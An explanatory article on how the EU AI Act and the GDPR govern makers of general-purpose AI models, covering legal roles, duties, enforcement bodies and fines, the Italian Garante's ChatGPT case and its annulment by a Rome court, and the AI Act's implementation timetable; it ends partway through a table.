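# General-purpose and generative AI under the EU AI Act and the GDPR

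## The two laws and the bodies that enforce them

Two European Union laws govern the companies that make large AI models. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 and covers almost any handling of information about identifiable people, whatever the technology. The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council (2024), covers AI products and the models inside them, and its duties for makers of general-purpose AI models became enforceable on 2 August 2026. A general-purpose AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, can do a wide range of tasks, and companies can build it into many products. "Generative AI" is the overlapping everyday term for software that produces text, images, sound or video.

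A company that trains a general-purpose AI model on text from the web and offers it in Europe will almost always fall under both laws, which different bodies enforce. Independent data-protection authorities in the member states enforce the GDPR. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the AI Act's rules on models through its AI Office and shares enforcement for finished AI products with national market surveillance authorities.

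In *EU AI Act*, a comparison of the two laws for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, Fazlioglu (2026) classes the AI Act as product-safety regulation with some concern for individual rights, and the GDPR as a law that directly enshrines fundamental rights.

### The GDPR: one training run

Suppose a company crawls the public web and trains a language model on the pages it collects. Those pages include a local newspaper's report of a planning dispute that names both neighbours, a dental practice's staff page, and a forum post in which someone writes about their depression under their real name.

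All three pages contain personal data, which the GDPR defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The GDPR makes no general exception for information that is already public. The company is the controller because it decides why and how to process the data, and "processing" covers collecting, storing and filtering the pages as well as training on them. A contractor that scrapes on the company's instructions is only a processor, with fewer duties. If the contractor also has its own purposes, the roles are less clear. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the national authorities agree on common readings of the GDPR, calls for a case-by-case analysis of each party's role.

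The company then needs a legal ground. Article 6 of the GDPR offers six, and for web scraping most of them drop out at once: the company has no contract with the dentist's receptionist, no statute obliges it to train a model, and it can hardly ask everyone named on the internet for consent. Private firms therefore tend to rely on legitimate interest. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft for public consultation, set out three conditions, and the company must meet all of them:

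- The company, or a third party, pursues a legitimate interest.
- The company needs to process the personal data for that interest.
- The interests and rights of the people concerned do not take precedence. Lawyers call this the balancing test.

Building a better product will usually count as a legitimate interest. Necessity is harder to show, since the same draft tells controllers to consider synthetic data before they collect real data. The balancing test is the most open-ended of the conditions, and the company can improve its chances of meeting it, for instance by leaving out certain categories of data.

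The forum post raises a further problem because it concerns health, one of the GDPR's "special categories" of data, along with religion, political opinions, ethnic origin and a few others. Article 9 forbids anyone to process such data unless a specific exception applies, and legitimate interest is not one of the exceptions. The company might argue that the post falls under the exception for information the writer has manifestly made public, but it would have to make that argument for every other post like it too.

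The people on those pages also have rights against the company:

- Information: the company must tell them that it holds their data, where the data came from and what it is for, normally within a month. The EDPB accepts that a scraper may not have to do this individually where it would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. The company must then inform people some other way, typically by a public notice.
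- Access: anyone can ask whether the company has their data, and get a copy.
- Correction and erasure: the neighbour can have a mistake put right and, in certain circumstances, have the data deleted.
- Objection: because the company relies on legitimate interest, the receptionist can object on grounds relating to her own situation. The company must then stop using her data unless it can show compelling reasons that override hers.

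Lawmakers wrote these rights with databases in mind. An engineer can easily delete a person's record from a training set, but a trained model stores what it has learned in billions of numerical parameters, with no separate entry for that person to remove. How far the rights apply to the model itself depends on whether it still contains personal data, which the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 leaves data protection authorities to decide case by case.

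The authority responsible depends on where the company has its main EU base. If that is Dublin, the Irish authority is the lead authority. It runs the investigation and sends a draft decision to the authorities in the other countries concerned. If they object and the authorities cannot agree, the EDPB settles the dispute with a binding decision. This arrangement, known as the one-stop shop, applies only to companies established in the EU. A company with no base there has no lead authority, so each national authority can proceed against it independently.

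An authority can order a company to change what it does, erase data or stop processing altogether. Such an order may harm a firm whose product depends on the data more than a fine would. Fines for breaching the basic principles, the rules on legal grounds or people's rights can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion risks up to €400 million. In September 2026 the EDPB adopted guidelines on how authorities should use fines in relation to their other corrective powers.

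### The AI Act: models, systems and who counts as what

Product-safety law, by contrast, sets conditions that a maker must meet to sell a product, as EU law does for machinery and medical devices. It mostly does not govern the relation between the maker and individual members of the public. APDCAT, the Catalan data-protection authority, says that the AI Act, unlike the GDPR, regulates the entry of AI systems into the EU market and does not set out to establish rights for citizens. This slightly overstates the difference, because the Act does let people complain to an authority and entitles them to an explanation of certain decisions made with high-risk systems. But it gives the neighbour in the newspaper report no right to have her name removed.

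The AI Act's focus on the market also affects when it applies. The GDPR applied to the imaginary company from the first page it downloaded. The AI Act, with some exceptions, does not apply to research, testing and development before a model or product goes on the market. Once the model is on the market, however, the maker has to account for how it trained the model.

The Act distinguishes the model from the AI system, which is the product a person uses. A chatbot, for example, is a system made up of a model plus an interface, standing instructions, filters and so on. The Act also distinguishes the provider, who develops a model or system and puts it on the market under its own name, from the deployer, who uses a system in its own work. If one firm sells access to a language model, a second firm builds a tutoring chatbot on it, and a school buys the chatbot, then the first firm is the provider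 of a model, the second is the provider of a system, and the school is a deployer. A pupil who uses a chatbot for private purposes is neither a provider nor a deployer. A company such as OpenAI, which makes both ChatGPT and the model behind it, is the provider of both a system and a model.

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, according to the European Commission's questions and answers on these models. The Act also requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it, as shown in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a text of the Act with the latest changes included, published by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a firm that fine-tunes someone else's model, which means training it further for a particular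 purpose, does not automatically become the provider of a new one.

None of these roles matches a GDPR role exactly, so an organisation has to determine its role under each law separately. The school is a deployer under the AI Act and probably also the controller for whatever its pupils type into the chatbot. The firm that sells the chatbot may be a processor for those conversations and a controller for its own training data.

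The Act grades its rules for AI systems by risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists four levels, the lowest of which is minimal risk. The highest covers nine practices that the Act bans, such as social scoring and, since December 2026, AI tools that make sexual images of real people without their consent. High-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, carry heavy requirements. Chatbots and image generators mostly fall under the lighter transparency duties of Article 50.

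The Act divides models into only two levels, those with systemic risk and those without, usually according to how much computation their training took. Systemic risks are large-scale risks specific to the most capable models, such as risks to public health, public security or fundamental rights. The Act presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities behind such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps on decimal numbers. Running continuously, 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ of these operations a second would reach that threshold in under twelve days.

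Computing power is a convenient measure because a company can estimate it before anyone knows what the finished model can do. But it is crude, because better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations. A fixed threshold will therefore miss models whose capabilities would once have required far more computation. The Commission can change the threshold, and it can designate a model below it whose capabilities or impact match those of models above it. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. If the Commission is not persuaded, the model remains classified as one with systemic risk.

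### What model makers have to do

Every provider of a general-purpose model has the duties in Article 53. In the wording now in force, which the European Commission's *Article 53* reproduces, the provider must:

- keep up-to-date technical documentation of the model, covering its training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request;
- give firms that want to build the model into their own systems enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own duties under the Act;
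- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for detecting and respecting rights-holders' reservations against text and data mining;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content it used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

A provider is exempt from the two documentation duties if it releases its model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights (the model's parameters) and information on the model's architecture and use. It must still meet the copyright policy and training summary requirements. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

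Providers of models with systemic risk have four more duties, in Article 55. They must:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to provoke harmful behaviour;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including those that stem from the model's development and use;
- track and document serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office without undue delay;
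- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

Neither list includes anything like the GDPR's requirement for a legal ground. The duties can still address privacy indirectly, since the definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights, and the training summary may help people guess whether a provider scraped a site they once wrote on. But a provider could fulfil all eight duties without checking whether it was allowed to use the forum post about depression.

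The wording is also very general. An engineer cannot tell from "sufficiently detailed" or "adequate" what to do in practice. Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to provide the missing detail, in a process that the AI Office organised, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters correspond to Article 53 and concern all providers of general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter corresponds to Article 55 and concerns only providers whose models pose systemic risk.

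Signing the Code is voluntary, and people easily overrate what it does. A signatory may rely on the Code to demonstrate that it complies with the Act. It does not get a presumption of conformity, which would oblige the regulator to start from the assumption that the company complies; under Article 53 only a harmonised European standard has that effect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the amending law that goes by the name of AI Omnibus, is blunt on the point: its recital 41 describes the codes as having "limited legal effect". It also removed the Commission's power to approve a code formally and give it general validity across the EU. The Commission now just publishes its assessment of whether a code is adequate. (Article 53 still refers to an "approved" code, apparently a leftover from the older text. Recital 41 makes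 clear that providers can rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.)

A company that does not sign the code of practice has the same duties as one that does, but it must prove that it meets them by showing the Commission its own "alternative adequate means of compliance". In the summer of 2025, Meta declined to sign, and xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, signed only the safety and security chapter, but Article 53 still applies to both companies.

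### Article 2(7): two separate tests

Under Article 2(7) of the AI Act, as worded in the AI Omnibus, EU data-protection law applies to personal data processed in connection with the Act's rights and obligations, and the Act "shall not affect" the GDPR. According to the European Commission's *Recital 10*, an explanatory passage from the Act's preamble, the Act does not change the duties of AI companies as controllers or processors, the rights of individuals, or the powers of the data-protection authorities.

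Article 2(7) has two exceptions, both narrow. Article 59 covers certain public-interest projects in regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised test environments. Article 4a covers detecting and correcting bias, but not ordinary training. A developer checking whether a model treats people of a certain ethnic origin worse may need data on ethnic origin, which the GDPR normally prohibits using. The Act at first allowed only providers of high-risk systems to use such data for this purpose. The AI Omnibus extended the permission to providers and deployers of other systems and models, but only where strictly necessary and where other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias.

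Complying with one law therefore does not prove compliance with the other. The imaginary company could sign the Code, keep perfect documentation and publish a candid training summary, and a data-protection authority could still find that it had no legal ground for scraping the dental practice's staff page. The summary might even help the authority reach that finding. Conversely, a company with an impeccable balancing test can still breach the AI Act by failing to publish a summary. A company that somehow trained on text containing no personal data would face little GDPR risk over its training, but all the Article 53 duties would still apply.

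A deployer that must assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights may cross-refer to the impact assessment it has already done under the GDPR. In other places the two laws are in tension. Fazlioglu, in an earlier edition of *EU AI Act*, noted that the logs the AI Act requires for high-risk systems may capture personal data, and that keeping them can complicate people's rights to access or erasure.

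Companies have asked for official guidance on handling such conflicts. In January 2026 the EDPB and the EDPS (the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions) said in a joint opinion that the EDPB and the Commission were writing joint guidelines, due later that year. In June, according to IAPP's *A view from Brussels* (2026), a first draft had yet to appear, and a final version was possible by the end of the year.

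### Who enforces what

Only the Commission can enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, so no national authority can fine a company for breaching Article 53 or 55. References to the AI Office in the Act legally mean the Commission, so the two names are interchangeable here.

For AI systems, the default enforcer is the national market surveillance authority, which checks products already on the market. The AI Omnibus gave the AI Office responsibility for two large categories of systems. The first is systems whose provider, or another company in the same corporate group, also made the general-purpose model inside, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The second is systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine, meaning one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the Commission has designated under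 the Digital Services Act. ChatGPT is in the first category. If a small firm builds a tutoring chatbot on somebody else's model, the national authority remains responsible for both the chatbot and the school that uses it.

Member states have been slow to name those national authorities. In March 2026, seven months after the deadline for naming national contact points, the Commission's list of them covered only eight of the 27 member states, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. Countries have also chosen different kinds of body. The law firm Freshfields reported that Germany had picked its Federal Network Agency for the central role, while some other member states were giving the job to their data-protection authority. In those countries one office enforces both laws, though it still has to apply each law's own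 rules.

The maximum fine under the AI Act depends on the breach. Providers of general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, starting on 2 August 2026 according to RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance guide. The maximum is the same for breaches of the transparency duties in Article 50. It rises to 7% or €35 million for the banned practices in Article 5, well above the GDPR's maximum. The limit is the higher of the two figures in the table, except that smaller companies get the lower one for most breaches of the rules on AI systems.

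| Duty | Law | Enforcer | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have a legal ground for using personal data; inform people; respect access, correction, erasure and objection | GDPR | National data-protection authorities; a lead authority in cross-border cases if the company has an EU base | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
| Technical documentation, information for downstream firms, copyright policy, training-data summary | AI Act, Article 53 | European Commission (AI Office) | €15 million or 3% |
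| Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity for models with systemic risk | AI Act, Article 55 | European Commission (AI Office) | €15 million or 3% |
| Tell people when they are dealing with AI; mark and label generated content | AI Act, Article 50 | AI Office if one group makes both model and system, or if the system is part of a very large platform or search engine; otherwise national market surveillance authorities | €15 million or 3% |
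| Stay clear of the nine banned practices | AI Act, Article 5 | AI Office or national market surveillance authorities, depending on the system, as for Article 50 | €35 million or 7% |

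## ChatGPT in Italy: data-protection law acts first

On 30 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The AI Act was still a proposal, so the Garante acted under the GDPR alone. It did not have to wait for a lead authority because OpenAI had no EU base.

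### The emergency order and its nine conditions

The case began with a software bug. For nine hours on 20 March 2023, ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's chats. It may also have exposed the names, e-mail addresses and partial card details of some paying subscribers, up to 440 of them in Italy. The Garante learned of the bug from the press and opened an inquiry, which soon went far beyond the leak. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that ended the inquiry, lists four concerns behind the emergency order:

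- OpenAI had not properly informed users, or the other people whose data it had collected, about what it did with their data.
- It had no legal ground for training its models on personal data.
- ChatGPT's statements about people did not always match the facts.
- OpenAI's terms set a minimum age of 13, but nothing stopped younger children from signing up.

The order formally restricted only the processing of personal data. But OpenAI could not run a chatbot with user accounts without processing such data, so it took ChatGPT offline in Italy.

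On 11 April the Garante offered to suspend the order if OpenAI met nine conditions, most of them by the end of the month. OpenAI had to publish a notice about its training that also addressed people who had never used ChatGPT. It had to let people object to the use of their data and have false statements about them corrected, or have their data erased if correction was technically impossible. It could no longer rely on its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and had to choose between consent and legitimate interest. It also had to ask users their age, submit a plan for verifying it, and run an information campaign in the Italian media on terms agreed with the Garante. None of the conditions required OpenAI to retrain or delete a model.

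ChatGPT returned on 28 April. IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* highlighted two of the changes, a more visible privacy policy and a new form that let EU citizens refuse the use of their data for training. OpenAI also chose legitimate interest as its legal ground and began to ask new users for their date of birth. It turned away children under 13 and required those aged 13 to 17 to confirm that a parent had agreed. It offered less on correction, saying it was still researching the problem and giving people an e-mail address and a form. That autumn it hired the contractor Yoti to check the ages of users in Italy by selfie, identity document or credit card. Yoti passed on only the result and a session number.

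On 15 May, for the information campaign, OpenAI presented the Garante with an interview its technology chief had given to *La Repubblica*, notices in two newspapers, a web page and a proposed video. The Garante replied that it had agreed to none of these. It later judged OpenAI's plans for further newspaper and television publicity unlikely to reach enough people.

### What the fine punished

In January 2024 the Garante formally charged OpenAI with breaching the GDPR. On 15 February the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's EU establishment and so became the lead authority. The Garante kept part of the case, arguing that only violations still in progress pass to a new lead authority and that it could itself punish those OpenAI had completed before 15 February. On that basis it fined OpenAI €15 million in a decision adopted on 2 November 2024 and announced on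 20 December. It also ordered a new six-month information campaign.

The Garante found that OpenAI could not prove it had chosen any legal ground for training ChatGPT before the launch on 30 November 2022. Many summaries state this finding more broadly. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), for instance, reports a finding that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT "without an adequate legal basis". OpenAI and its lawyers began to document its legitimate interest in January 2023 and finished a first draft on 24 February. OpenAI replied that the GDPR had not applied until people in the EU discovered the service and used it. The Garante rejected this. It held that the test is whether a company intends to offer a service to people in the EU, and that OpenAI had made a free, easy-to-use website available worldwide. The Garante left it to the Irish authority to decide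 whether legitimate interest can justify such training at all, a question that soon came up again over Meta's training on European users' posts.

The Garante's finding that OpenAI failed to inform people properly is harder to dispute. The privacy policy was only in English, and people signing up saw the link too late to read it before entering their data. In the policy, OpenAI told users it might use their data to "improve" its services, which few would take to mean training a language model. The policy contained no information for non-users. OpenAI pointed to more than 170 posts, research papers and other documents it had published since 2016, but the Garante saw no reason why an ordinary person would have read them. ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly users in Italy in March 2023, but the training data potentially concerned every Italian with any information about them online.

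The Garante used contract law to reach its finding on age checks. OpenAI cited its contract with the user as the legal ground for providing the chatbot, and its terms required teenagers to have a parent's permission. Because nobody checked, the company could not show that its contracts with teenagers were valid. OpenAI objected that neither Italian law nor the GDPR requires an age-verification mechanism.

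OpenAI had reported the March bug to the Irish authority within the GDPR's 72-hour limit, but it didn't set up its Irish subsidiary until the next day. According to the Garante, a company without an EU base must notify the authority of every country with affected users.

The Garante fined OpenAI €320,000 for failing to notify it of the bug, and €9 million for the failings on legal basis, information and age checks together. The remaining €5.68 million, more than a third of the total, was for the botched publicity campaign, because OpenAI had disobeyed an order that was a condition of its return to Italy. The total fine was about 1.58% of the company's 2023 turnover.

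### A task force in place of a lead authority

Until February 2024, any national authority could open its own case against OpenAI. Besides the Italian case, Cross-Border Data Forum lists investigations in Spain, France, Poland and several German states. Because the one-stop shop did not apply, OpenAI could have faced a different ruling in each country on the same training run. The EDPB therefore created a ChatGPT task force on 13 April 2023, two days after the Garante set its conditions, to coordinate the national authorities.

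The task force could not decide a case or impose a fine. Its May 2024 report gave "preliminary views" and noted that the national investigations were still under way. OpenAI had its Irish base by then, and a footnote said that pending proceedings over continuing infringements should move to the lead authority. The Garante treated continuing infringements in much the same way that November.

### False statements about real people

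Suppose ChatGPT falsely tells someone that the neighbour from the newspaper report on the planning dispute once went to prison. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, and a controller must take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that are inaccurate for the purpose it uses them for. But there may be no wrong entry to correct. The newspaper report may be accurate, and the training data may contain nothing about the neighbour going to prison. The model generates likely sequences of words, and in this case a likely sequence was false. It may give a different answer if asked again.

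The security researcher Lukasz Olejnik complained to the authorities in Poland that ChatGPT had invented details of his biography, and in April 2024 the privacy group noyb filed a complaint in Austria about ChatGPT's accuracy.

OpenAI told the Garante that when someone requests a correction, it trains the model further to remove the error where possible. If that fails, it filters the output so that ChatGPT no longer gives the information about that person. For erasure requests, OpenAI said it uses a similar filter and doesn't use the data to train future models.

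Neither method is like correcting a record. Further training changes how likely the model is to repeat the error, but the company cannot point to a false statement it has replaced with a true one. A filter is more reliable, but it can suppress accurate information along with the error. That may suit the neighbour, but it is a poor remedy for a researcher who wants people to find a correct account of his career. A crude filter on a name could also affect other people who share it.

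How accurate the law requires ChatGPT to be depends largely on how one defines its purpose. According to the Garante's summary of the EDPB task force's report, the task force accepted that OpenAI processes data to train a language model, and not necessarily to provide accurate information. But it thought users would probably take the answers as fact, so OpenAI had to explain how the system generates text and how unreliable the result can be. It added that such warnings do not release a company from the accuracy principle. This undercuts OpenAI's main defence, that it had warned users by pop-up since the launch. The task force's view leaves open what a company must do besides warning users, given that OpenAI says no language model can be fully accurate. The Garante did not answer that question either. It treated the inaccuracy as a continuing violation and sent this part of the case to Ireland.

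### The Rome court annuls the fine

OpenAI challenged the decision in court. In March 2025 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the court of first instance, suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the whole decision because the Garante no longer had the competence to issue it.

The court relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion on companies that set up an EU base while a case against them is pending. Under the opinion, the case passes to the authority in the country of that base unless the first authority has already taken its final decision. The Garante had lawfully opened proceedings in January 2024, but it issued its decision nine months after the Irish authority became the lead authority. To defend its distinction between finished and continuing violations, the Garante cited a passage of the opinion saying that such questions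 "mainly" concern continuing ones. The court replied that "mainly" does not mean "only". It added that an authority must know whether it is competent before it examines the merits, which it cannot know if competence depends on the kind of violation it finds. The court also noted that other national authorities had already sent their files on OpenAI to Ireland.

OpenAI had raised ten objections, and the court examined only this one. The judgment therefore leaves open whether the company broke the GDPR.

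Lawyers disagree about what happens to the violations now. The law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), expects the Irish authority to take them up, writing that the file "merely changes hands". Christakis and Monga, in *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), doubt that it can. They argue that a lead authority's competence comes from the company's base in its country, and OpenAI had no such base when it launched ChatGPT. If they are right, the judgment has shut out the authorities of all the affected countries without replacing them. They also say that the court dismissed the distinction between finished and continuing violations without examining it. That is a little unfair, since the court gave several reasons for rejecting the distinction, though it never asked which of OpenAI's violations were over.

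The EDPB's opinion supports the law firm's reading because it says pending proceedings continue before the new lead authority. But the opinion is guidance and cannot give an authority powers that the GDPR does not. Christakis and Monga suggest that the EU's Court of Justice may have to settle the question.

No fine is currently in force. Digital Policy Alert's timeline of the case, *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026), ends with the annulment. The day after the judgment, before seeing the court's reasons, the Garante said it could not yet assess whether to appeal. The reasons became public on 28 May, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026). The questions of accuracy and legitimate interest have been with the Irish authority since the Garante's decision of November 2024.

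### Replika and DeepSeek

Before it acted against ChatGPT, the Garante blocked Replika, a companion chatbot from the American company Luka, in February 2023, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. In 2025 it fined Luka €5 million. It also fined the maker of Character.AI, a similar service, €158,000 for failings over data and the protection of minors, as Multiplayer.it's *Il Garante della Privacy multa Character.AI per violazioni nella protezione dei dati* reported.

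In early 2025, the Garante (2026) restricted the two companies behind DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, from processing Italian users' data. The app had gained millions of downloads within days. OpenAI had negotiated and was back within a month, but DeepSeek did not engage with the GDPR's requirements, according to Cross-Border Data Forum. The ban was still in force in March 2026.

DeepSeek has no EU base, so a dozen authorities are investigating it in parallel, much as they did with OpenAI in 2023. Christakis and Monga use DeepSeek to illustrate a possible consequence of the Rome judgment. If the company opened an EU office and had it recognized a month before one of those authorities issued a fine, that fine would be invalid, and so would every other fine still pending.

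### The same conduct under the AI Act

If OpenAI launched ChatGPT today the same way it did in 2022, most of the Garante's objections would still fall under the GDPR alone.

| Conduct in 2022 and 2023 | Would it also breach the AI Act now? |
|---|---|
| No documented legal ground for training | No. The Act does not require one. |
| No clear information about training on personal data | Partly. Article 53 requires a public summary of the training content, but not a notice to the people concerned or an explanation of their rights. |
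| False statements about named people | Not in themselves. The Act sets accuracy requirements for high-risk systems, not for ordinary chatbots. |
| No age checks | No, unless the system exploits children's vulnerability in a way that Article 5 bans. |
| No report of the March bug to the Garante | Possibly, if the model has systemic risk and the leak counts as a serious incident. The report would go to the AI Office. |
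| Failure to run the agreed publicity campaign | No. The Garante ordered it under the GDPR. |

The Italian case overlaps most clearly with the AI Act on the disclosure of training data. OpenAI told the Garante that more than 99% of the data for its models' initial training came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, but only in November 2023, in reply to a second formal request. The AI Act now requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content even if no authority asks for it.

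The bug is a less certain case. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, and data protection is a fundamental right. But the fault was in the software that delivered answers to users, not in the model, and it affected few people, so it would be hard to classify as a serious incident involving the model.

The Garante could not bring even the overlapping charges itself, since the AI Office supervises both ChatGPT and the model inside it.

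### Two readings of the episode

Some see the Italian case as proof that the GDPR could govern generative AI without waiting for a special law. ChatGPT was offline in Italy within days of the Garante learning about the bug, and within 29 days of its order the Garante had obtained a privacy notice, a way for people to refuse the use of their data for training, and an age gate. Some of these changes reached users well beyond Italy. At a hearing in April 2024, OpenAI said that the Garante's instructions had improved its data protection and that the measures were now part of how the company worked. The Cross-Border Data Forum, though critical of the authorities' record on fines, doubts that any of this would have happened voluntarily. The Rome judgment also leaves the emergency power in place, since the court named Article 66 of the GDPR as an exception to the one-stop shop. That article lets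 a national authority take urgent provisional measures even where another authority has the lead.

Others mainly see the limits of an order from one country. OpenAI could comply by switching off ChatGPT in Italy while it negotiated, and the age verification it later introduced covered only Italy. It mostly changed the notices, forms and checks around the model, since the Garante had not asked it to change the model itself. The fine took another 19 months, and a court then overturned it. According to Cross-Border Data Forum, by March 2026 no other European authority had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch.

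The record supports the optimistic reading about the product, but it does not show that the authorities could settle the law. The Garante had called the training unlawful in March 2023, but its final decision held only that OpenAI had documented its legal basis too late. Neither the Garante, which passed the question to Ireland's regulator, nor the Rome court decided whether OpenAI was entitled to train on the personal data of people who had never used ChatGPT.

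## From proposal to enforcement: the AI Act's timetable

The Garante could act against ChatGPT in March 2023 because the GDPR already applied. The AI Act was then almost two years into its negotiation, and the Commission did not gain the power to fine the maker of a general-purpose model until 2 August 2026. Lawmakers spent part of that time writing the law, and the rest consists of waiting periods they included in it.

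### A proposal without general-purpose models

The Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021. It would regulate AI by use, banning a few practices and imposing heavy requirements on high-risk uses and very few on everything else. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) mentions chatbots mainly as an example, alongside deepfakes, of systems that needed only "minimum transparency obligations". National authorities would enforce the rules, and the proposal did not include an AI Office.

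The proposal regulated AI systems according to their use, which made it hard to apply to a model with no particular use. A firm that turned a language model into a tool for sorting job applications would have had to meet the high-risk requirements, but the company that made the model would have had no duties of its own. Nineteen months before ChatGPT came out, the Commission called this framework "comprehensive and future-proof in its fundamental regulatory choices".

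Governments had noticed the gap before then. The Council of the EU's *General Approach on AI Act* (2022) announced the member states' common position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release and too early to be a response to it. The position covered general-purpose AI, but according to *A new approach to regulating AI* (2022), on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, the high-risk rules would not apply to such systems directly. A later implementing act, a piece of secondary legislation, would settle how they should apply. The blog's examples are speech recognition and image recognition that someone might build into live facial recognition. These components have a specific function, whereas a chatbot can be used for almost any task.

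Even this went too far for the employers' federation BusinessEurope, which objected that broad regulation of general-purpose AI "defies the logic of the risk-based approach". The objection has some force, because the same model can write poems or grade exams, and it seems fair to put the burden on the firm that chooses the risky use. But that firm often cannot see how the model's maker trained it, let alone fix a fault in the training.

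Parliament adopted its amendments on 14 June 2023, after half a year of public argument about ChatGPT. They added duties for providers of "foundation models", roughly what the final Act calls general-purpose AI models. These providers would have had to reduce foreseeable risks, check the quality of their training data, write technical documentation and register their models in an EU database. Providers of generative models would also have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they trained on.

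In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the models themselves and favoured codes of conduct instead. The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December. It kept binding duties but divided them into the two levels now in Articles 53 and 55, so that only providers of the most capable models must assess and mitigate risks. It also kept codes as a voluntary way to show compliance. Parliament approved the final text in March 2024 and the Council in May, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

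### The reasons for each wait

None of the duties applied on that first day. Article 113 sets the dates on which they start, and Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*, on the law firm's website, preserves the original version. The European Commission's *Recital 179* reproduces the lawmakers' reasons for most of them:

- The bans applied after six months, on 2 February 2025, because lawmakers considered the risks unacceptable. They also expected the bans to have an effect on civil-law proceedings before the enforcement system was complete.
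- The duties for general-purpose models applied after twelve months, on 2 August 2025, because the technology and its adoption were moving so fast. Codes of practice were due three months earlier so that providers could show compliance on time.
- The rules on national authorities and on the bodies that certify high-risk systems also applied after twelve months. That machinery had to be running before the high-risk rules began.
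- Most other rules were to apply after 24 months, on 2 August 2026.
- High-risk AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, got 36 months, until 2 August 2027. The recital gives no reason for the extra year.

Lawmakers excluded Article 101, on fines for providers of general-purpose models, from the twelve-month group. The Commission's powers to demand information from these providers, test their models and order changes are in a chapter that also did not apply until the general date. Providers therefore had binding duties for a year before anyone could enforce them.

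Recital 179 doesn't explain this either. The European Commission (2025) comes closest to giving a reason in its guidelines for model providers, where it accepts that some might be unable to implement every measure immediately. The Code of Practice had also come out in July 2025, more than two months late and only weeks before the duties applied. The Commission promised that, during the first year, it would treat signatories who had not yet implemented all their commitments as acting in good faith.

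During that year, the Commission could already decide which models carried systemic risk, and providers of such models had to notify it. The AI Office received information from these providers and held what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues with them. A provider that refused to cooperate risked starting on bad terms with its regulator, but it could not yet be fined.

### The GDPR's two years

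In May 2022 France, which then chaired the Council's meetings, proposed lengthening the general wait between the Act's entry into force and its application to 36 months. The Council of the EU's *Texte de compromis de la présidence* (2022) says that governments and companies needed more time to prepare, and cites the GDPR as the example to follow. But the GDPR's own wait was only two years, from its entry into force on 24 May 2016 to its application on 25 May 2018. The final AI Act returned to a general wait of 24 months.

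The GDPR's transition period also worked differently from the AI Act's. All of the GDPR's duties applied from a single date in May 2018, and authorities could fine companies from that day. There was no general exemption for existing practices, so companies had to bring them into line by then. Until that date, the 1995 Data Protection Directive still protected people and national authorities were already in place, whereas the AI Act had no predecessor for general-purpose models.

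However, the AI Act took five years and three months to go from the Commission's proposal to its general application date, while the GDPR took six years and four months.

### What the AI Omnibus moved

On 19 November 2025, less than nine months before the high-risk rules were due to apply, the European Commission proposed postponing them in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). The rules would apply some months after the Commission confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, and no later than 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Parliament and the Council instead made those two dates the fixed start dates.

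The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) entered into force on 27 July 2026, only six days before the original deadline for high-risk systems. Until then, companies with such systems had to prepare for a deadline they expected to be dropped.

| Rules | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| The eight original bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
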